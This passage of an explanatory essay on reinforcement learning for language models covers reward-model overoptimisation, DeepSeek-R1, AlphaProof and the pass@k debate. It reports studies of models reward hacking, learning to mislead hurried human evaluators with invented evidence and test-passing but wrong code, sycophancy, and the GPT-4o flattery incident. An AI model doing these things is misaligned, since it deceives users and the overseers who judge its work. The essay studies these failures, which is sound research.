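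*DeepSeekMath* offers a simpler reason why fresh answers might help, which is that old answers contain few of the mistakes the new model makes. It compared fine-tuning a model on correct solutions to mathematics problems from the original model with fine-tuning it on correct solutions from the model as it was being trained. The two did about equally well at first, but the version with fresh solutions did better later, when the trained model's writing had become less like the original's. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related point that a model can surpass its example answers only if the reward leads it to explore beyond them.

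Lambert, who has trained such models, writes that RL methods "continue to win out" even though DPO is far simpler, and admits that the reasons are hard to identify. So the part of classical RL best supported here is the oldest, learning from the rewards of one's own attempts. Swamy and colleagues' experiment provides no evidence for PPO's value network, because their online method didn't have one.

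Value functions may still have a use. Brown and colleagues trained a chatbot by a method from the value-based side of RL, which learns how good each action is and derives the policy from that. They define the value of a token as

q(s, a) = β ln(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + V(s)

which is DPO's formula for the reward applied to one token, with the value of the unfinished answer in place of β ln Z. Training moves these values towards targets built from TD errors, weighted by λ as in Sutton's TD(λ). Ordinary one-step TD learning would be unsuitable, they note, because the score arrives only at the last token. Correcting the values automatically changes the policy, since the policy is part of the formula.

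On summaries and dialogue with a one-billion-parameter model, this method matched PPO on reward after subtracting the KL penalty, and another language model preferred its answers to PPO's. Its updates are also provably equivalent to those of a modified PPO. So value learning works for chatbots when it is set up carefully, but the comparison was with PPO, which RLOO had already beaten on both kinds of task.

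### When the environment replies

All of this applies to single answers. When an assistant searches the web, runs programs or talks with a user over several turns, it can't control the replies it gets, so the transitions become uncertain again. Lambert's comparison of RLHF with standard RL also allows for this exception, since training over many turns can be modelled as a longer episode.

The bandit formula for the best policy no longer holds when the assistant uses tools whose replies are random. Suppose it can make one of two searches. Search A finds a page that leads to a reward of 2 half the time, and otherwise leads to 0. Search B always leads to a reward of 1. The reference model chooses each half the time, and β is 1. Both searches have an average reward of 1, so the best policy keeps the reference probabilities and incurs no penalty. Applied to complete runs, the bandit formula would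 instead weight the lucky run by e² and choose search A 61% of the time. That is wrong because the assistant can't make the search engine return the better page more often. Hong and colleagues' formula for MDPs avoids this error because q* averages over the possible replies first, which gives 1 for both searches. DPO's derivation starts from the bandit formula, so it doesn't carry over unchanged.

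REINFORCE and its descendants still work because they don't require the transition probabilities. They do need one adjustment, which *CriticSearch* (2025) describes for models that use a search engine. The tokens in the search results become part of the text, but developers leave these tokens out of the gradient because the model didn't choose them.

Credit assignment is a bigger problem. GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, so if an assistant finds the right page and then misreads it, training discourages the search as much as the misreading. Michie's matchboxes had the same fault in 1961. It matters little when the model writes a single answer of a few sentences, but a run with dozens of searches and replies contains many separate decisions, and the final reward depends partly on luck.

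Researchers have responded by returning to finer-grained credit assignment. Even for a model without tools, *DeepSeekMath* got better results when a reward model scored each step of a solution instead of only the end. *Every Step Counts* (2026) assigns credit step by step to a model that uses tools to turn questions into database queries, and compares this approach with GRPO and similar methods. *CriticSearch* brings back a critic, but it evaluates the run in hindsight, while Barto and Sutton's critic had to predict failure before the pole fell.

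## What changes when the reward is a learned judgement and not a game score?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks chatbot training is much weaker than AlphaGo's because its reward is a learned judgement. "RL is powerful. RLHF is not," he wrote in an August 2024 post, *RLHF is just barely RL*. He asked readers to imagine that DeepMind had trained AlphaGo the way developers train chatbots.

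If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo using human feedback, as ChatGPT was trained, it would have shown people pairs of board positions and asked which they preferred. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, it would have trained a reward model to imitate their judgements, and then trained the policy to reach positions with high scores. Karpathy gives two reasons why this would not have produced interesting results. The first is that the positions people like are not necessarily winning ones. The second, which he considers much worse, is that RL would soon find odd positions, unlike anything in the reward model's training data, that get very high scores by accident.

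He reports that chatbots do this too. A model may start to answer many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model scores it highly. Developers can add such answers to the training data as bad examples, but the chatbot then learns others that score highly, so developers have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, could train for 40 days.

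The title of the post is an exaggeration, since PPO is an RL algorithm whatever the source of its reward. The Go example is also a little unfair. People misjudge unfinished positions, but if they compared finished games, they would nearly always pick the winner, and a reward model trained on their choices would be almost right. Chatbot labellers do see finished answers, but a mistake in one can take an hour to find, whereas anyone can count the score of a finished game of Go.

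AlphaGo also relied on a learned judgement, its value network's estimate of who was winning. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as the later Go program KataGo showed when it lost to ring-shaped attacks. But the rules of Go decided every training game, so when the network overrated a position that came up in self-play, the result corrected it. In RLHF, the reward model usually stays fixed while the chatbot trains, and the training includes no check that would catch a bad answer with a high score.

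### Measuring overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far training can go before it does harm. Checking real quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, and then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models.

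They did this in two ways, using either PPO without a KL penalty or *best-of-n sampling*, in which the chatbot writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling involves no further training. With both methods, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Raising the reward model's score past the point where real quality stops improving is called *overoptimisation*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

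If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's flaws reduce it later. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000.

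Suppose RL has α = 1 and β = 0.4. The gain is 1.45 at d = 2 and peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5. By d = 10 it has dropped to 0.79, and beyond d = 12.2 the chatbot is worse than it was before RL. Neither the peak nor the decline shows up in the reward model's score.

Gao and colleagues' analysis also separates Karpathy's two complaints. Some of a reward model's error is noise. If the noise varies as much as real quality does, and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Optimising such a score produces half the improvement it shows, but doesn't make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues attribute falls in quality mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping.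 Karpathy seems to be right that this is a worse problem than noise.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α under RL, so quality peaked later and higher. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference. Surprisingly, a chatbot with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the stronger model did not exploit the reward model any faster.

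Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out labellers' mistakes because its gold model is right by definition. Real labellers do make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those too.

### What later work adds

Removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in RL also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

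Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits the gain. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is well below ln M, the developer is wasting information. If it is well above, the extra drift brings no real improvement and risks overoptimisation.

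Aouad and colleagues tested how the gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score followed √ln M closely, although ln M fitted almost as well. Under either formula, a tenfold increase in comparisons adds no more than the previous tenfold increase did, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix the reward by hiring more labellers. However, they used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left tests with human labels and RL training to future work.

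Answer quality also doesn't have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Errors matter when they favour the answers that training moves towards.

### Long answers and convincing mistakes

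The best-known way for a chatbot to exploit a learned reward is to write longer answers. Gao and colleagues saw chatbots trained like InstructGPT write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The 2024 study of DPO found that a length correction did not reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

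A mistake that the chatbot has learned to make convincing is harder to notice than an answer that is too long or full of apologies. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for such mistakes in two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

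After PPO training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the experiment, but the work was hardly more correct. On reading questions, when the reward model had learned from judgements of the same task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before RL. With a general reward model trained on ordinary chatbot preferences, they accepted 70%, up from 47%. Their acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points.

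The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder cases. For programming, Wen and colleagues used no reward model and instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because pilot evaluators had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. This part of the experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from a hurried reviewer's standards, even if a program applies them perfectly. With more time, people would probably have caught more mistakes, but ordinary labellers often work quickly too.

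### Flattery

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear instead of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When users replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

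Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences were causing sycophancy by having GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data by 23 features, such as truthfulness. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But people also favoured truthful answers, and no feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Optimising against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

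Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when RL increases sycophancy. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by eʳᐟᵝ, where r is the reward and β is now the strength of the penalty. So the chatbot agrees with a false belief more often after RL exactly when answers that agree have a higher average eʳᐟᵝ than answers that correct it, which can't be determined from the average rewards alone.

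Suppose the original chatbot agrees with a user's mistake half the time and corrects it the other half. Corrections always score 1. Agreeing answers usually score 0, but one in ten is charming enough to score 5, so they average 0.5. With a strong penalty for departing from the original chatbot (β = 10), the share of agreeing answers drops slightly, to 49%. With a weaker penalty (β = 1), it rises to 85%, and nearly all of those answers are the charming ones. A reward model that gives corrections a higher average score can therefore still produce a chatbot that usually flatters, if the developer optimises hard enough.

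Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on prompts in which the user hints at a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that didn't. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) doubt that people simply like flattery. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, and they took this into account when grading more than 40,000 examples from three human preference datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%. In Community Alignment, a dataset with labellers from five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement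 was often strongest when the user was right.

The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, labellers preferred the less agreeable answer by 2 points. So whether human feedback leads to sycophancy depends partly on who the labellers are and what the developer asks them. But even a weak preference for agreement can still do damage, because RL amplifies small differences in reward.

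### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which millions of people were using. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

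ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurements of how much each change contributed.

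How the checks before release failed is perhaps more instructive. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users' results were positive. The user trial was bound to be a poor safeguard because it measured whether users liked the answers, as the new reward signal did, so a model that had learned to please them would pass. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

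### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the chatbot can move from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty, which discourages this movement, had the same effect on the gold score, their measure of real quality, as stopping the training earlier. At any given distance from the original model, the score was no higher with the penalty than without it. A limit can therefore prevent the worst damage, but it didn't raise the peak score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

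Collecting new comparisons works better. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with very small models and a gold model in place of people. In each round, the gold model compared answers from the latest chatbot, and a new reward model learned from the results. In the first round, the chatbot's true score collapsed below zero at high divergence, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Karpathy expected developers to find new bad answers after every repair. Some overoptimisation did remain, but it shrank from round to round, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

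Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far was clearly better than using only the newest. Restarting the chatbot from its fine-tuned version each time was also safest, because a chatbot that had already overoptimised often failed to recover.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also proposes a remedy, which is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If one model scores an answer too highly by accident, the others may not, so combining the scores can limit the error, especially if the program uses the lowest one. Wolf and colleagues tried this with the reward models from successive rounds. With the smallest models, averaging the scores was hardly better than using the newest reward model alone. With models about twice the size, ensembles did almost as well as pooling all the data. Ensembles can't help much when all the reward models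 share a mistake, such as one made by the labellers.

Using fewer human labellers is one way to avoid their mistakes. In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using a short list of written principles, and its choices train the reward model. Shapira and colleagues think their results support such methods, since an AI judge may not share people's preference for agreement. But the principles can give it that preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to mislead an AI judge. A small model trained with judges that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with judges that played them down. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

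Developers now often base the reward on a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a particular prompt, such as "mentions the risk of bleeding". An AI judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions and checked the judge against a panel of three stronger models.

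With a weak judge, the medical model increasingly received credit it hadn't earned. Early in training, the whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly accepted as met, and this share later rose to 65%. Often a criterion had two requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even using the stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. The panel preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should include, and very little was for penalising errors or padding. The trained model's answers were more complete,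 but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random part of each one at every training step. Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. Neither approach provides an exact score for answers to open-ended questions, as the rules of Go do for a finished game.

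### When there is no score to use

The obvious reply to Karpathy is that Go has an exact score only because its aim is simple. The rules determine who wins, and nothing else counts. If DeepMind had wanted a program that taught beginners well or played beautiful games, it would have needed human judgement too. Many chatbot answers need human judgement for the same reason. Lambert's example in *Lecture 5* is explaining opportunity cost, where somebody has to judge whether the explanation is clear, accurate and complete.

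This reply answers Karpathy's first complaint when the output is a joke or a poem. There may be no fact about whether a joke is funny apart from how people react to it, so their reactions are the target and not a poor substitute for it. The reply is weaker for medical answers, which can be wrong even if every labeller likes them. It also doesn't address accidental high scores for outputs like "The the the the the the", which nobody likes.

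Karpathy accepts that RLHF is useful, because labellers can give better guidance by comparing answers than by writing them. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, for example, but could pick the best of several. Swamy and colleagues give a similar explanation for the success of online training. Karpathy also expects RLHF to reduce made-up facts if the reward model is good enough to catch them. InstructGPT's reward model evidently wasn't good enough, since InstructGPT's rate of made-up information rose during RL.

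## Can a language model surpass its human teachers, as AlphaGo Zero did?

Preference training can make a chatbot write better than the people who wrote its examples, because labellers can recognise a better answer than they could write themselves. It is much less likely to improve the chatbot beyond what labellers can recognise. For example, if they can't tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one, they will reward both.

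AlphaGo Zero had no such limit. It played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did, and the rules still decided every game correctly. A chatbot has no opponent when it answers a prompt. A developer could create one by having two copies answer and rewarding the one a judge prefers. But the copies would then compete to please the judge, who gets no better at finding mistakes as the answers improve. Even in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, where the judge was right by definition, the gains from repeating RLHF levelled off after about three rounds.

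For some tasks, though, a program can take the judge's place by checking the model's output. In mathematics, it can compare the final answer with the known one or check whether a proof is valid. In programming, it can run the model's code on a set of tests. A reward based on such a check is called a *verifiable reward*, and it is usually 1 if the output passes and 0 if it doesn't. The rest of the training can work as before.

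### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

One of the best-documented examples is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and later described in the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). The researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning might hold a model back, so they skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters.

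The model was prompted to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for following this format. The reasoning itself was not scored. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GRPO calculated each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Leaving the format aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

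Training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. This is close to the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its first run.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, far above the average human competitor's. It reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. The model also learned to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its steps and tried other approaches. One intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" partway through a solution.

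The "Zero" means less here than in AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights. DeepSeek-V3 Base had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model may have learned from those indirectly. To test whether RL depended on such text, the researchers also applied RL to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. After RL, the mathematics model scored 22.3% on the same AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. So RL could improve reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model, but it needed a capable starting point. Two smaller general models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not improve meaningfully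 on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not a good chatbot. It mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable example solutions, further fine-tuning and a preference-based reward model for general questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%. DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage, because the researchers found that longer use could lead R1 to exploit it.

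The development of R1 also offers some evidence on whether human examples hold a model back. After fine-tuning on the readable solutions and a first stage of RL, the model scored 74.0% on AIME, slightly less than R1-Zero's 77.9%. The evidence is weak because that stage also rewarded the model for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered its performance.

### Why tree search failed for DeepSeek

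DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo's search. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team had the model break its answers into marked steps, so that Monte Carlo tree search could explore different continuations of each step. A value network guided the search, and the team then trained both the model and the value network on the answers it found.

The researchers blame two problems. First, there were so many possible continuations that they limited how many the search could try at each point, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. Second, the value network has to judge a half-finished argument, and they found it hard to train one accurate enough for each round to improve on the last. AlphaGo's value network had a similar job but could learn from millions of finished games. Search did help an already trained model answer questions, and the researchers stress that their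 failure doesn't prove the method can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into RL with verifiable rewards, using 256 tokens as one step. Longer steps left fewer branches to explore, which made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest descendant of AlphaZero among these systems, and it does use tree search. It works in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat proving as an MDP:

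- The state is what Lean shows at that point of the proof: the facts available and the goals still to prove.
- An action is a *tactic*, a short command that takes the proof forward. For example, a tactic might define p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 that is greater than 1, a useful step in proving that there are infinitely many primes.
- The reward is −1 for every tactic, so short proofs have higher returns.

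If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need 3 and 5 more tactics, the return from that point is −5, the return of the longer part. Adding the two returns would give −8. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the program to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates the return, much as AlphaGo Zero's network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. Search probably works better in Lean than it did for DeepSeek because the moves are clearer. Lean immediately rejects a tactic that makes no sense, and it keeps an exact record of what is left to prove.

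AlphaProof started from human work. Its network first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. The RL stage also required statements to prove, which self-play doesn't supply. Go programs don't have this problem, because every game starts from the same empty board. The researchers therefore used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions, which gave them about 80 million statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

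For very hard problems, AlphaProof continues training during the test. It generates many variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general ones, and learns from trying to solve them. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, it solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With 12 hours of search, it solved 43.7%. With the extra training, which took an average of 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 58.3%.

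At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean, and each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of computing, far longer than contestants get.

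### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

AlphaGo Zero discovered corner sequences that nobody had known. It is less clear that RL gives a language model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that RL mostly makes the model more reliable at what it could already do.

They measured this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k for one problem, they let the model make n attempts, counted the number of correct ones, c, and calculated

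pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. With four attempts, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k. Suppose that before RL a model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, and that after RL it solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. Its average pass@1 over the two problems rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves the easy problem and solves the hard one 92% of the time, so its average pass@256 is 96%, compared with 50% after RL.

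Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models trained with RL, many of them released by other groups, solved more problems when given one attempt at each. The *base models*, the versions from before RL, caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

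The researchers also followed one model through its training. The table gives its scores on competition problems, in percent.

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on new ones. The training set had only 2,000 problems, so at 128 per step the model went through it about 29 times, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its own training set 1.6 times. Some of the decline in the last column may therefore come from overfitting. With three other algorithms, including PPO, final pass@256 on the new problems was level with the base model's or slightly above it. These results are better evidence that RL failed to expand the range of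 problems the model could solve than that RL narrowed it.

*Distillation*, or fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@k at every k. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that it was more effective than RL for small models. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME after fine-tuning on R1's answers, but 47.0% when trained with RL instead. Distillation needs a stronger teacher, though, so it can't explain how the strongest model gained its abilities.

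### What pass@k can't show

With many attempts, a model can solve a problem by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six AIME problems that had a clear verdict. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is practically impossible.

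Even someone who reads the solutions can miss errors. One base-model solution that they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then gets a total of 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right.

Pass@k at a large k also measures an ability that few users can benefit from. For anyone who asks for one answer, pass@1 is the relevant measure. If a model is right once in 256 attempts, the user has to pick out the right answer, which is easy when tests can check a program but hard for most questions.

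### The replies

*ProRL* (2025) argues that RL does extend what a model can solve if training runs long enough. Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table had 450 steps, and they left open whether much more RL could overtake the base model. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2026) defend RL with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They argue that RL favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the result. The stricter measure deals with lucky guesses, but someone or something has to grade the reasoning, and if the grader is another model, the score is again a learned judgement.

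A more basic argument against RL is that a model can't learn from a success it never has. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning produce no reward. AlphaGo Zero avoided this because it played an opponent of equal strength and so won about half its games. The paper proposes a curriculum that presents problems in an order the model can cope with. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives theoretical and experimental support for a similar idea, that RL improves the model on simple subtasks it can sometimes solve, and the improved skills combine into long solutions that the base model did not produce.

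A calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a solution depends on six decisions and the base model gets each of them right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem once in a million attempts on average, so RL on this problem alone would almost never produce a reward. But if training on easier problems raises the success rate for each decision to 90%, the model will solve the hard problem 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes RL's contribution similarly, as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

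The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as "new". The base model would practically never have solved the problem, but every decision in that solution was possible for it, so one could say that RL only made existing abilities more reliable. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero learned nothing new either, since its first, random network gave every legal move some probability.

AlphaProof provides the best evidence that RL can go beyond the starting model. By the end of training, it solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions couldn't reach this level even with vastly more search. AlphaProof had about 80 million statements to practise on and a check on every step, while Yue and colleagues studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that mostly learned from smaller sets of problems with one reward per answer.

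### The loss of variety

Yue and colleagues' result resembles one AlphaGo's designers saw in 2016. The policy trained by RL won more games but supplied worse candidate moves for the search. The search needs varied candidates, and so does a program that samples 256 answers and checks each one.

Researchers measure variety by *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Entropy usually falls during RL with verifiable rewards. Yue and colleagues sampled the trained model's tokens more randomly, until its entropy matched the base model's. This raised its pass@k slightly, but the base model was still ahead at large k, so the lower entropy explains only part of the gap.

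The KL penalty, which should preserve variety in a model's answers by keeping it close to its starting point, didn't help either. A run with a small penalty had about the same pass@1 as one without it, but a much lower pass@128. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 improved pass@128 somewhat, probably because rare correct solutions were more likely to appear and earn a reward.

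RL doesn't remove all the variety. *DeepSeek-R1* gives R1's pass@64 on AIME as 90.0%, about ten points above its pass@1.

### The theorems of 2026

By late 2026, language models had gone well beyond competition problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", the company's language model. Many mathematicians considered this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers the most important open problem in their field. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step is valid.

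Nobody can yet follow the proof. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Such a proof is still usable because Lean can check it, much as the rules of Go can settle a game whose moves no spectator understands. People must confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, but that statement is short.

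So a language model can surpass its human teachers, at least with a mathematician's help and in a field with an exact check. It is unclear how much of this is due to RL. In his announcement, Alpöge credited himself and Claude together. The result also depended on pretraining, the amount of computation, and presumably a very large number of attempts that Lean could check. DeepMind published AlphaGo's ratings with different parts removed, but no one appears to have published a test of the model behind this proof without its RL stage. AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are better evidence about RL, even though the problems they solved were far easier, because their developers described the training and published scores from before and after it.

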